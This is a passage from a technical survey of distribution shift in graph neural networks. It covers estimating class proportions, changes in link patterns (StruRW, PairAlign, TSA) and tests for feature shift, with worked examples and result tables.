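1. For each labelled node v, compute a weight ρ(v), its average closeness to the target nodes.
2. Within each true class j, recompute the error rates with these weights. The rate for predicting i is the total weight of class j nodes with prediction i, divided by the total weight of all class j nodes.
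3. Solve the constrained least-squares problem with the new rates.

The ideal weight is Q(v)/P(v), the chance of sampling v in the target divided by its chance in the labelled sample. Within class j, the ratio of the two sampling chances is this weight times P(Y=j)/Q(Y=j), which is the same for every node in the class. This factor therefore cancels in step 2, so the method doesn't require the unknown class shares.

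For example, suppose 100 labelled papers are on topic 1. The GNN gets 95% right among the 80 in the core of the topic and 70% right among the 20 on its border with other topics, so its overall true-positive rate is 90%. If all target papers come from the border, putting full weight on the 20 border papers gives the correct rate of 0.7, and the estimate becomes (0.45 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.5. If border papers get only nine times the weight of core papers, the rate is 0.78 and the estimate is 0.43. However, using only the 20 border papers raises the standard error of the true-positive rate from 3 to 10 percentage points.

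The weights depend on a measure of closeness called a kernel. The shortest-path kernel is exp(−λd), where d is the number of links between two nodes. With λ = 1/2, a labelled node has weight 0.61 if it is one link away from a target node and 0.14 if it is four links away. The PageRank kernel is based on the probability that a random walk from a target node ends at the labelled node. Both kernels are zero when no path connects the two nodes, so all the weights are zero if the source and target are separate networks, like those for two Twitch regions.

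### Using the neighbours' predictions

Adjusted counting also fails if the classifier confuses one class with a mixture of others, because the columns of the confusion matrix C are then linearly dependent. Damke and Hüllermeier's second method, neighbourhood-aware counting, pairs each node's predicted class with the most common prediction among its neighbours. With K classes there are K² possible pairs, so the confusion matrix becomes K² × K.

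In a network of photography products that Amazon customers buy together, the classifier often mistakes products in category 7 for category 1 or 6. Products that truly belong to category 1 or 6 nearly always have neighbours with the same prediction as their own. Mixed pairs of predictions, such as a product predicted as 1 with a neighbour predicted as 6, are common for category 7 and so help distinguish it from the other two.

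The method relies less on individual predictions to distinguish the classes, but more on stable neighbourhoods. A change in class proportions alone alters the mix of neighbours, as in the earlier citation example, so it would also change how often each pair occurs.

### What the experiments found

Damke and Hüllermeier tested both methods on three citation networks (CoraML, CiteSeer and PubMed) and two Amazon co-purchase networks. They used 5% of nodes to train each classifier, 15% to estimate its error rates and 80% as a pool for test sets of 100 nodes. They simulated label shift by drawing test nodes to match skewed class proportions, and a regional shift by collecting nodes outward from a starting node.

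Under label shift, adjusted counting reduced the error on every network. With a graph attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, the mean absolute error per class fell from 4.8 to 3.0 percentage points on CoraML and from 3.1 to 1.5 on Amazon Photos. These tests favoured the method because they drew nodes from a fixed graph, so each node kept its neighbours and the change in class proportions did not affect message passing.

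The results for regional shift were more mixed. The table gives errors in percentage points for the same GNN.

| Method | CoraML | CiteSeer | Photos | Computers | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the source proportions | 18.4 | 26.8 | 16.2 | 11.8 | 30.3 |
| Average the predicted probabilities | 7.4 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| Adjusted counting | 5.6 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| Neighbourhood-aware counting | 5.8 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 9.6 |
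| Neighbourhood-aware counting with PageRank weights | 5.7 | 20.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 7.3 |

Location weights helped on Computers and PubMed but tripled the error on CiteSeer, which Damke and Hüllermeier suspect was due to a poor choice of kernel. They conclude that location weights generally help under regional shift, but their results support this at most for absolute error. On relative error, which penalises mistakes on rare classes more, plain adjusted counting had the best average rank with all three GNNs they tested. Using neighbours' predictions helped most with a classifier that ignores links. Under label shift, it cut that classifier's error on CoraML from 4.8 to 3.3 points, while the attention network's error barely changed.

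On PubMed, averaging the predicted probabilities worked better than any correction. This can happen when P(Y|v) is fixed and the predicted probabilities are accurate. Their average over the target nodes is then already the correct class share, and a correction designed for label shift introduces an error. The two procedures suit opposite assumptions, so choosing between them requires knowing how the nodes were collected.

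### Comparing whole probability vectors

Counting discards information, because many different sets of predictions have the same totals. KDEy, a method by Moreo and colleagues, keeps the full vector of class probabilities for each node. It estimates the density p̂_j of these vectors in each class j by placing a small bell curve around every labelled node's vector. One version then chooses the class shares q that make the target's vectors most likely, by maximising

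Σ_x log Σ_j q_j · p̂_j(s(x)),

where s(x) is the probability vector of target node x. Standard KDEy assumes that these densities are the same in the source and the target.

Damke and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift*, drop that assumption and instead assume that P(Y|v) is fixed, as in their earlier method. They weight each labelled node's bell curve by ρ(v), so p̂_j describes class j as it appears near the target nodes. They also mix the PageRank kernel with a constant, λ · PageRank + (1 − λ), so that remote nodes keep some weight when λ is below 1.

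The experiments used the same five networks and added test sets collected by random walks. With a GCN on those sets, the error averaged over the networks was 5.6 points for adjusted counting, 4.6 for standard KDEy and 4.3 for KDEy with location weights at λ = 0.9. Most of the improvement over adjusted counting therefore came from using whole probability vectors. On PubMed, averaging the probabilities was again better, with an error of 5.7 points against 8.7 for the weighted KDEy.

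The experiments also partly explain the difficulty with CiteSeer, a graph of many disconnected pieces. At λ = 1, labelled nodes in other pieces get no weight, so the estimate may depend on very few nodes. With APPNP, a GNN that spreads predictions along links, the CiteSeer error under outward sampling was 11.0 points at λ = 1 and 4.6 at λ = 0.9. A kernel that matches the sampling process is not necessarily the best. Outward sampling depends on distance, yet the shortest-path kernel did worse than the PageRank mixture.

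### Estimating the share of unseen classes

All of these methods divide the whole target among the known classes, so a new topic biases their estimates, as it did the estimate from word frequencies. If 20% of target papers are on a new topic, the GNN assigns 90% of them to topic 1, and topic 1 keeps its 30% share of the rest, the predicted share is 0.8 · 0.41 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 51%. The correction changes this to 44%, but the true share is 24%. The equations still fit perfectly, so the fit doesn't reveal the error. Neighbourhood-aware counting has more equations than unknowns, so a poor fit could in principle reveal that some assumption is wrong, though not which one.

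*Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) treats the unknown part of the target as contamination and aims to limit its effect on the estimated shares of known classes. Researchers often estimate the size of that part with positive-unlabelled learning, where the labelled nodes of known classes are the "positives" and the target is an unlabelled mixture of known and unseen classes.

One estimator starts with a score for how much a node resembles the known classes. For each threshold, it divides the fraction of unlabelled nodes whose scores reach the threshold by the same fraction for labelled nodes. It takes the smallest ratio as the share of unlabelled nodes that belong to known classes. If 10% of labelled nodes and 7% of unlabelled nodes reach some threshold, known classes make up at most about 70% of the unlabelled nodes. The estimate is exact if no unseen-class node reaches that threshold.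 If the true known share is 70% but 2% of unseen-class nodes reach the threshold, the ratio becomes (0.7 · 0.10 + 0.3 · 0.02) / 0.10 = 0.76, and the estimated unseen share falls from 30% to 24%.

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Impact of Heterophilic Structures on Graph Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, show why this is harder on graphs. The estimator needs some nodes whose features and surroundings make them certain to be positive. Links between positives and negatives make their representations more alike, so there may be no such nodes, and the estimated share of positives is then too high. Their method, GPL, learns a weight for every link and lowers the weights of links that would make known positives look negative when labels spread through the graph. It alternates this step with training the classifier and estimating the share.

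They tested GPL on ten networks, treating the largest class as positive and labelling half of its nodes. On Cora, where most links join nodes of the same class, the true share of positives among the unlabelled nodes was 0.18. Seven earlier methods had mean errors of 0.02 to 0.09, and GPL had a mean error of 0.01. On Squirrel, where 78% of links join different classes, the true share was 0.11, and the errors were 0.10 to 0.39 for the earlier methods and 0.02 for GPL. GPL was less reliable on Chameleon, with an error of 0.07 for a true share of 0.13. The same calculation applies to unseen classes, but each test drew its labelled and unlabelled positives at random from one class in one graph, so the tests included no label shift.

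Label shift among the known classes can look like an unseen class. Suppose an online shop's source products are half sports and half kitchen goods, and its target products are 20% sports and 80% kitchen goods, with no new classes. If sports goods get the highest scores, the smallest ratio is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the estimated share of new products among the target products would be 60%.

Estimating each known class's share separately avoids this mistake, because the remainder belongs to unseen classes. Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, developed a consistent estimator for class proportions when one class has no labelled examples. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, allowed the known classes' shares to change arbitrarily and a new class to appear, while P(X|Y) stays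 fixed. Their methods improved target accuracy by 10–25% over earlier approaches on image, text and medical data. Neither paper addresses graphs, where P(X|Y) would also have to cover each node's surroundings.

In *Novel Node Category Detection Under Subpopulation Shift*, Chung, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) study graphs with both label shift and a new class. Their method, RECO-SLIP, trains a GNN to give low novelty scores to source nodes while keeping the average score of target nodes above a chosen level. They repeat this for several levels and keep the model that flags the most target nodes without exceeding a set false-alarm rate on the source. A second training objective makes linked nodes' representations similar, on the assumption that links mostly join nodes of the same class. In tests on five networks, RECO-SLIP detected new categories better than existing methods. However, the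 share of nodes it flags only roughly estimates the share of new ones. If the features of known classes have also shifted, the GNN can flag target nodes from those classes without raising any false alarms on the source.

### Nodes whose labels change over time

Class proportions can also change when existing nodes switch class. In *Chasing Label Shifters*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied three networks, each split into successive snapshots. Between snapshots, an average of 2.6% of researchers changed their main field, 4.1% of social media users moved between mostly real and mostly fake news, and 18.8% of listeners changed their favourite genre. Switches in opposite directions cancel out, so many nodes can change class without any label shift.

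Seven GNNs designed for changing graphs were all less accurate on switchers than on other nodes, by up to 50 percentage points. In the music network, which has five genres, up to 76% of the errors on switchers were predictions of the old genre, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly. Kim and colleagues attribute this to message passing. A switcher's neighbours often still belong to its old class, so their messages keep its representation near that class. Compared with correctly classified switchers, misclassified ones had fewer neighbours in their new class and had previously had more in their old one.

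Such errors make estimated class shares lag behind the true ones. One of the models, GCN-GRU, was 97% accurate on stable researchers and 64% accurate on switchers. Suppose a field grows from 30% to 40% of researchers entirely through switching, and these accuracies apply equally to both classes. Adjusted counting based on the error rates for stable researchers would estimate the new share at 36.5%, capturing about two-thirds of the true increase.

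Kim and colleagues' remedy, CHASE, adds three things to an existing model. The first is a training penalty that pulls switchers' representations towards their new class, most strongly when few neighbours share it. The second is a component that uses changes in a node's features and surroundings to estimate the probability that it has switched. The third is a final classifier that receives this probability, the previous prediction and the node's own features, without any message passing. CHASE raised GCN-GRU's accuracy on switchers from 64% to 82% for researchers, from 58% to 70% for news readers and from 50% to 80% for listeners. Accuracy on stable researchers fell slightly, from 97.0% to 96.3%. With these figures, the field in the example would appear to grow by 8.5 points instead of 6.5. CHASE treats a switch as all-or-nothing, so it doesn't respond to a gradual change of interests until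 the label changes.

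## How can a change in the pattern of connections be estimated?

Anyone with both graphs can count their links, but working out how those links relate to the classes is harder because the target graph's labels are missing.

### What the links show on their own

The simplest measures are density and degree (a node's number of links), but both can miss a large change. Suppose that in the earlier example of 1,000 papers on two equally common topics, authors stop favouring their own topic, so that every pair has a link with probability 0.0125. Papers still average 12.5 links, and the density is unchanged.

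Clustering, the tendency of a node's neighbours to link to each other, does reveal this change. The expected number of triangles falls from about 395 to 325, and random variation is only about 20. The spectrum, the set of eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix, also changes. The expected matrix for the original network has two non-zero eigenvalues, 12.5 (the average degree) and 7.5 (which reflects the division into two groups). When authors ignore topics, the second eigenvalue drops to zero. But neither measure shows whether the groups were topics or something else, such as research institutes.

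Bao, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Matcha*, therefore distinguish degree shift from homophily shift. Degree shift is a difference in the distribution of degrees, especially the average. For example, when an online shop expands to a new country, its new customers may have few purchases in common. We can measure this directly from the two graphs. Homophily shift is a change in

h = average over nodes of (neighbours in the node's own class) / (all neighbours),

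which requires the target's labels.

Distinguishing a change in homophily from a change in degree matters because they need different corrections. Bao and colleagues analyse a CSBM with two equal classes and a one-layer GNN that adds a multiple of the neighbours' average features to each node's own. The best multiple is d(2h − 1), where d is the degree and h is the homophily. If a node has 10 neighbours, all in its own class, the best multiple is 10, so each neighbour counts as much as the node itself. If homophily then falls to 0.5, the best multiple falls to 0, because neighbours no longer carry information about the class. If the degree falls to 1 instead and homophily stays the same, the best multiple is 1. In the citation example, the best multiple is 12.5 · 0.6 = 7.5, which is also the eigenvalue that reflects the two groups. The two values are equal in any CSBM with two equal classes,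 so in that idealised case the links alone determine the best multiple.

Matcha adapts a trained GNN to shifts in homophily and degree without estimating either. It adjusts how much weight the GNN gives to neighbours at each distance, so that nodes with the same predicted class have similar representations. When homophily fell from 0.8 to 0.2 on CSBM graphs, Matcha raised accuracy from 73.6% to 89.7%. When the average degree fell from 10 to 2, the improvement was much smaller, from 86.5% to 88.6%.

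Homophily is also a coarse summary when there are more than two classes. If physicists start citing mathematicians instead of biologists, homophily stays the same. The edge-type distribution is more detailed, giving the share of links that join each ordered pair of classes. An undirected link counts once in each direction.

### StruRW: comparing link probabilities

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Re-weighting Improves Graph Domain Adaptation*, introduced the term "conditional structure shift" and a method for reducing it, StruRW. The method estimates the probability of a link between class i and class j as

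B_ij = (links from class i to class j) / (nodes in class i × nodes in class j).

For the source graph, the classes are the true labels. For the target graph, they are pseudo-labels, the GNN's own predictions. StruRW then changes the training data to resemble the target. In the source graph, a message from a class j node to a class i node gets the weight

(1 − λ) + λ · B_ij(target) / B_ij(source).

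If links between two classes are twice as common in the target as in the source, StruRW gives messages along those links up to twice as much weight during training. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, limits how much StruRW relies on the pseudo-labels. StruRW recomputes the weights as training improves the predictions.

Liu, Li and colleagues tested StruRW on CSBM graphs with three classes, keeping features and class proportions fixed. The probability of a link within a class was 0.02 in both the source and target graphs, but the probability of a link between classes was 0.016 in the source and 0.002 in the target. StruRW raised accuracy from 36.5% to 85.2%.

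The results on real citation networks were more mixed. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.2% when the GNN trained on papers from the ACM database and predicted topics in the DBLP database, but only from 64.7% to 65.1% in the opposite direction. On three splits of the arXiv network, it changed by less than one percentage point. The paper's measure of conditional structure shift, an average relative difference in link probabilities, doesn't explain these differences. It is 7.4 in both directions between ACM and DBLP, and still fairly high, at 2.6, for the arXiv split by degree, where StruRW made almost no difference. One reason may be that a change in density alone raises the measure. Halving every link probability gives a value of 0.75, although each node's mix of neighbours stays the same.

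More fundamentally, errors in the pseudo-labels can make StruRW detect a shift that hasn't happened. Suppose the target has the same link probabilities as the source, and the GNN classifies 90% of papers in each topic correctly, with independent errors. If 80% of links join papers on the same topic, only 69% will join papers with the same predicted topic. In practice, errors on linked papers often coincide, which can bias the estimate in the other direction.

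### PairAlign: correcting for classification errors

PairAlign, the method of Liu, Zou and colleagues, applies the confusion-matrix correction for class proportions to links. Write P(i, j) for the share of a graph's links that run from class i to class j, and P(i) for the share of link ends in class i. P(i) generally differs from the class's share of nodes, because a well-connected class has more link ends. PairAlign uses three ratios:

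- **w_ij = P_T(i, j) / P_S(i, j)**, the change in the share of each edge type.
- **α_i = P_T(i) / P_S(i)**, the change in each class's share of link ends.
- **γ_ij = w_ij / α_i**, the change in the probability that a neighbour of a class i node belongs to class j.

PairAlign weights messages in the source graph by γ. Weighting them by w instead would also multiply the total message to each node of class i by α_i, on average.

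Only the edge types in the target are unknown. If the GNN makes each combination of errors on linked nodes equally often in both graphs, the share of target links with predicted types i and j is

ν_ij = Σ P_S(predicted i, j | true k, l) · P_T(k, l),

where the sum runs over all pairs of classes k and l. Multiplying and dividing each term by P_S(k, l) gives

ν_ij = Σ P_S(predicted i, j and true k, l) · w_kl,

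or ν = Mw in matrix form. We can compute M from the labelled source links and ν from the predictions on the target, so only w remains. Liu, Zou and colleagues derive the system by assuming that the errors at the two ends of a link are independent given the classes. That is stricter than necessary. Because M comes from actual links, coinciding errors do no harm if they coincide in the same way in both graphs.

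With K classes, the system has K² unknowns. Solving it also requires a more accurate classifier than correcting the class proportions does. With two classes and independent misclassifications, if a GNN is 90% accurate on each class, correction multiplies errors in the predicted class shares by up to 1/0.8 = 1.25, and errors in the predicted shares of edge types by up to 1/0.8² ≈ 1.6. At 60% accuracy, these factors are 5 and 25.

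### One ratio, two causes

PairAlign's γ can change even when P(A|Y) does not. Suppose topic 0 grows from 50% to 60% of papers in the citation example, while the link probabilities stay at 0.02 within a topic and 0.005 between topics. Links within topic 0 now make up 0.6² · 0.02 / 0.0128 = 56% of the total, where 0.0128 is the new density.

| | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 0 | 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
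| Share of links in the source | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Share of links in the target | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Predicted share, with a 90% accurate GNN | 0.475 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| w | 1.41 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| γ | 1.07 | 0.71 | 1.36 | 0.91 |
| Ratio of link probabilities | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Solving ν = Mw gives the correct w from the predicted shares in the third row. Topic 0's share of link ends rises from 0.50 to 0.66, so α₀ = 1.31. The γ for topic 0 to topic 0 is therefore 1.41 / 1.31 = 1.07. A topic 0 paper has more topic 0 neighbours simply because there are more such papers to cite.

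To find out whether the link probabilities have changed, we also have to divide by the class shares:

B_ij = density × P(i, j) / (share of class i × share of class j).

For links within topic 0, this gives 0.0128 · 0.5625 / 0.6² = 0.02, as in the source. The same formula gives 0.005 for links between topics. PairAlign already estimates β_i, the ratio of class i's target share to its source share, which the previous section called w_i. The ratio of link probabilities is therefore w_ij / (β_i β_j), multiplied by the ratio of the densities.

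This calculation is sensitive to errors in the class shares. If we estimate topic 0's share at 55% instead of 60%, the link probability appears to be 0.024 within topic 0 and 0.016 within topic 1, and we wrongly conclude that citation patterns have come to differ between the two topics.

StruRW's weights are proportional to w only if class shares are unchanged, although Liu, Zou and colleagues treat the two as equal. StruRW divides by the number of nodes in each class, so with perfect pseudo-labels it would give every edge type in the example a weight of 1. Those weights correctly indicate that P(A|Y) has not changed, but they are the wrong correction for training, because 86% of a topic 0 paper's neighbours are on topic 0 in the target, compared with 80% in the source. The right correction for training is γ.

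The same mixing affects the PairAlign paper's measure of "conditional structure shift". For each class, the measure compares the mix of neighbours in the two graphs by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, and then averages over classes. Three of the paper's artificial target graphs have identical link probabilities and differ only in class shares, yet their values are 0.167, 0.150 and 0.239.

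### The training loop and its penalties

Like the correction for class proportions, the equation for w requires each class's representations to be alike in both graphs. Making them alike requires γ, which depends on w. PairAlign handles this circularity by alternating between the two:

1. Set all the ratios to 1.
2. Apply γ to messages in the source graph, and train the GNN on the source labels with each node's loss multiplied by its class ratio β.
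3. Every few rounds, predict labels in both graphs and recompute M, ν and the ordinary confusion matrix.
4. Solve for w and β, calculate α and γ, and return to step 2.

Each round should make the next estimate more accurate, but Liu, Zou and colleagues don't prove that the loop converges to the true ratios. If the early predictions are poor enough, the first weights could make the representations less alike.

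Two forms of regularisation limit this risk. One extends the earlier penalty on class ratios to edge types by adding λ‖w − 1‖ to the error ‖Mw − ν‖. The other handles rare edge types by adding a small constant δ to both shares before dividing them. If an edge type's share appears to rise from 0.0005 to 0.002, the ratio is 4 without δ and 2 with δ = 0.001. For a common type whose share rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the ratio stays at about 1.25. Regularisation is important when there are many classes. For example, the arXiv graph of papers up to 2007 has 40 subject areas and therefore 1,600 edge types, but its edge list has only 5,849 entries.

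A strong penalty can cancel the estimate. The entries of M add up to 1, so with the objective as published, any λ above 1 makes every w exactly 1. For the arXiv and ACM/DBLP tests, Liu, Zou and colleagues chose λ from values between 1 and 80. Unless their code scales the terms differently, the estimated edge types probably contributed little to the gains on those networks. The training also differed in other ways, such as an added component on ACM and DBLP that aligns the two graphs' representations.

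### What PairAlign's experiments found

The largest test used citation networks from six countries, with 377,000 papers. The GNN had to predict each paper's venue from 19 named venues and one class for all others. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the ten pairs of countries. The last row gives the average change in the mix of neighbours, calculated from the true labels.

| | US to China | US to Japan | US to Russia | US to France | China to Russia |
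|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 26.9 | 37.6 | 21.7 | 20.1 | 10.9 |
| StruRW | 31.6 | 37.2 | 29.0 | 22.7 | 17.9 |
| PairAlign, label weights only | 27.0 | 39.0 | 21.4 | 20.6 | 11.4 |
| PairAlign, edge weights only | 37.9 | 47.4 | 35.1 | 28.6 | 32.1 |
| PairAlign, both | 40.1 | 47.4 | 37.1 | 25.2 | 33.3 |
| Change in neighbour mix | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Edge weights account for most of the improvement. Label weights alone make little difference, even for the shift from the US to China, where the class proportions differ by a total variation distance of 0.27. Adding them to edge weights raises accuracy by about two points for that shift but lowers it from the US to France. Some results varied widely between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points for edge weights from the US to Russia.

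Liu, Zou and colleagues report that the improvements closely match the measured shifts. This is roughly true of relative improvements for GNNs trained on the Chinese network. In percentage points, however, edge weights helped least for GNNs trained on the US network and tested on the French one, although that pair has the second-largest shift of the ten.

The earlier particle-collision example shows even more clearly that a gain in accuracy doesn't measure a shift. Its data sets differ in the average number of other collisions. Going from 10 to 30 involves the same two graphs as going from 30 to 10, so the average shift is the same size. From 10 to 30, edge weights raised the F1 score from 48.2 to 56.0 out of 100. From 30 to 10, they lowered it from 64.2 to 58.4, while label weights raised it to 67.1. Liu, Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to imbalance in the source data. With 30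 other collisions, particles from the main collision are rare, and a GNN trained on such data tends to miss them.

### TSA: adapting without the source graph

StruRW and PairAlign both train a new GNN using the source graph. That graph may be unavailable if, for example, a bank can't share its customers' transactions. *Structural Alignment Improves Graph Test-Time Adaptation* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TSA, which starts from a trained GNN. It needs only a table from the source graph, showing how often a neighbour of a class i node belongs to class j.

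TSA changes messages in the target graph to resemble those in the source, so its weights are the inverse of PairAlign's:

γ_ij = P_S(neighbour in j | node in i) / P_T(neighbour in j | node in i).

In the citation example, the weight for messages between topic 0 papers is 0.80 / 0.86 = 0.93. The method has four steps:

1. Refine the GNN's predictions on the target with an existing adaptation method.
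2. Estimate γ from the refined predictions and apply it to messages between nodes with confident predictions.
3. Adjust the balance between each node's own representation and its neighbours', depending on the layer and the node's degree.
4. Refine the predictions again.

TSA is restricted to confident predictions because it doesn't have the true classes at either end of a target link, and a wrong prediction can be worse than no correction. Suppose a message between two topic 0 papers should have a weight of 0.93. If the GNN misclassifies the receiving paper as topic 1, the weight becomes 0.73. If it misclassifies the sender instead, the weight becomes 1.40. Both are further from 0.93 than the uncorrected weight of 1. PairAlign doesn't have this problem because it weights source links, where the true classes are known.

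TSA measures confidence by entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln K when all K classes are equally likely. It applies γ to a link only if both nodes have entropy of at most ρ ln K. With 20 classes and ρ = 0.1, a node meets this limit if one class has a probability of at least about 96% and the rest is spread evenly. Hsu and colleagues found on CSBM graphs that weights based on pseudo-labels worked much worse than weights based on true labels, but that low-entropy nodes had higher accuracy after weighting.

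However, the filter affects only where TSA applies γ. TSA still estimates γ from the predictions for all nodes, without correcting for classification errors, so the estimate can have the same bias as StruRW's. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on confusion matrices can be more robust, but say that these often require further training to align the two graphs. They also note that a single γ for the whole graph may help its dominant regions while harming others.

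On the citation networks, most of the improvement came from the method in steps 1 and 4. The table shows percentage accuracy with T3A, which assigns each node to the class with the closest typical representation.

| | US to China | US to Russia | US to France | China to US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 31.9 | 29.2 | 24.8 | 37.4 |
| T3A alone | 41.5 | 46.4 | 40.3 | 46.5 |
| TSA with T3A | 41.7 | 46.6 | 43.5 | 48.1 |

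The untreated scores differ from those in the PairAlign paper, so these results don't show which method is better. On CSBM graphs, where the changes in connections were larger, TSA's neighbourhood weights mattered more. In one test with changes in both class proportions and connections, TSA combined with T3A reached 65.6% accuracy, compared with 45.7% without the weights. Hsu and colleagues set ρ to 1 on these graphs, which admits every node, so this result isn't evidence for the confidence filter.

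### How accurate are the estimates?

Higher accuracy is only indirect evidence that an estimated shift is correct, because the weights might help for another reason, such as reducing the influence of unreliable neighbours. Hsu and colleagues replaced TSA's table of source statistics with a uniform guess, under which a paper's neighbours are equally likely to belong to any class. This changes γ, but accuracy with T3A barely fell, from 41.7% to 41.6% from the US to China and from 48.1% to 48.0% from China to the US. Hsu and colleagues take this as evidence that TSA remains useful when the source statistics are unknown. It also means that the gains on these networks provide very little evidence about whether γ is right.

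Hsu and colleagues also measured the error in γ on CSBM graphs, where the true value is known. The root mean squared error was 0.69, 1.48 or 2.45, depending on the method used to refine the predictions. Adding noise to the features increased these errors by less than 10%, which they interpret as robustness. But the errors were already large. The link probabilities and class shares in their eight main CSBM settings imply that assuming no shift, with γ = 1 for every pair of classes, would give an error of between 0.6 and 2.0. The error of 2.45, which came from the LAME method, is larger than that in all eight settings, yet TSA still improved LAME's accuracy in each of them. The other two estimates might be better or worse than assuming no shift, depending on the setting.

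Liu, Zou and colleagues report the true size of each shift, but not how close PairAlign's estimates came to it. They could have checked, because they used 20% of the target's labels to choose between models. If the labelled nodes are a random sample, about 4% of links have a label at both ends. In the Chinese network, that is around 11,000 of the 286,000 entries in the edge list, which is enough to estimate the shift directly for the common edge types.

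When only a few nodes can be labelled, sampling links is more efficient than sampling nodes. A random sample of 200 papers from the 102,000 in the Chinese network would probably contain at most one or two links between them. Labelling the papers at both ends of 100 random links takes about the same effort. If 80% of all links join papers of the same class, this sample estimates that share with a standard error of about four percentage points. Papers with many links are overrepresented in it, so the share of papers in each class, which is needed to calculate link probabilities, has to be estimated from a separate random sample of papers.

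## How can a change in node features be measured, and which shift explains lost accuracy?

Node features are visible in both graphs, so we can compare them without labels. It is harder to tell whether a feature change made a model less accurate, because the classes and connections may have changed too.

### Comparing raw features

A two-sample test checks whether two samples could plausibly have come from the same distribution. A common version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two nodes' features:

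MMD² = (mean k within the source) + (mean k within the target) − 2 · (mean k between source and target).

In the citation example, suppose the share of abstracts containing "protein" rises from 50% to 62%. Let k be 1 when two abstracts agree about the word and 0 when they differ. The mean of k is 0.5 for two abstracts from the 50% set, 0.529 for two from the 62% set, and 0.5 for one from each, so MMD² is 0.5 + 0.529 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.029. With many features, a common choice is a Gaussian kernel, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as two feature vectors move apart. The MMD between two distributions is then zero only if they are identical, so with enough data it can detect any change in P(X).

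The alternative is to train a classifier to tell source nodes from target nodes. If it is right more than half the time on new nodes, drawn equally from both graphs, the features differ. Here the best rule is to guess "target" whenever the word appears, which is right 56% of the time. The classifier should use only each node's own features, because a classifier with message passing could tell the graphs apart by their links.

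### Why connected nodes are a problem

Two samples differ a little by chance even when nothing has changed. A permutation test estimates how much. We pool the nodes, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recompute the measure and repeat many times. If the original value exceeds 95% of the values from the random splits, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test assumes that, without a shift, every split of the nodes is equally likely.

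Linked nodes often violate that assumption, since papers by the same research group tend to share vocabulary. Suppose 1,000 target papers come from 100 groups of 10, and the correlation in the use of "protein" within a group is 0.3. The standard deviation of the number of papers with the word is then about 30, compared with 16 if the papers were independent. If we expect 500 such papers and find 540, the difference is 1.3 standard deviations, but we would calculate 2.5 if we ignored the correlation. Shuffling papers individually breaks up the groups, which makes false alarms more likely.

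One remedy is to shuffle whole groups, which works if there are enough of them and they are nearly independent of each other. Another is to keep one paper per group. That removes the dependence within groups but leaves only 100 papers, which raises the standard error of the word's frequency from 3 to 5 percentage points.

*Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference* (2019) describes a useful preliminary check that shuffles the values across nodes while keeping the links fixed. If linked nodes resemble each other more in the real data than in the shuffled data, an ordinary test is unsafe. The paper also warns that dependence may be present even when the measured resemblance is small. *Measuring the Graph Concordance of Locally Dependent Observations* (2015) proves that a related form of permutation inference is approximately valid for large networks, provided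 the largest number of neighbours of any node grows slowly enough as the network grows. In a citation network, a few papers with thousands of citations could violate that condition.

For time series, *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) calibrates the MMD by giving observations random weights that are similar for nearby times, which imitates the dependence between observations. Its proof requires that this dependence fade faster than the sixth power of the time gap and that the two samples be independent. Neither condition transfers easily to graphs. Nodes have no natural order, the number of nodes within r links can grow exponentially with r, and source and target nodes may be linked if they belong to the same network.

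### Comparing learned representations

Many adaptation methods compare the representations that a GNN computes instead of the raw features, which mixes changes in features with changes in links. If authors in the citation example stop favouring their own topic, the word's frequency stays at 50%. But the expected share of neighbours with the word falls from 68% to 50% for topic 1 papers and rises from 32% to 50% for topic 0 papers. A test on representations would detect a shift, even though no paper's text has changed.

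Even "raw" node features can change when the graph's structure changes. In the Elliptic data, 71 of the 165 features that Maganti used summarise each transaction's neighbours, so a change in payment patterns alters them too.

Message passing can also magnify a feature shift. *Explaining and Adapting Graph Conditional Shift* (Zhu, Jiao et al., 2023) analyses a one-layer GCN on a two-class CSBM. Averaging over D neighbours divides the noise by √D but leaves a shift common to all nodes unchanged. Relative to the noise, the shift therefore grows by a factor of √D, while the gap between the classes grows by only √D · (2h − 1), where h is the homophily, because some neighbours belong to the other class.

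For example, suppose each class's average lies one standard deviation from the midpoint between the classes, and nodes have 16 neighbours and a homophily of 0.8. By the paper's formulas, the two models have these accuracies in percent:

| Shift of both classes, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using only a node's own features | 84.1 | 83.1 | 80.0 |
| One-layer GCN | 99.2 | 94.2 | 75.0 |

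The GCN loses more accuracy at both levels of shift, but it is still the better model at 0.3.

### A change in P(X) is not a change in P(X|Y)

Label shift changes the feature distribution P(X) but not P(X|Y), the distribution within each class. P(X|Y) can also change while P(X) stays the same. If two topics are equally common, and a word's frequency falls from 80% to 70% in topic 1 and rises from 20% to 30% in topic 0, its overall frequency stays at 50%, so a two-sample test on this word does not detect the change.

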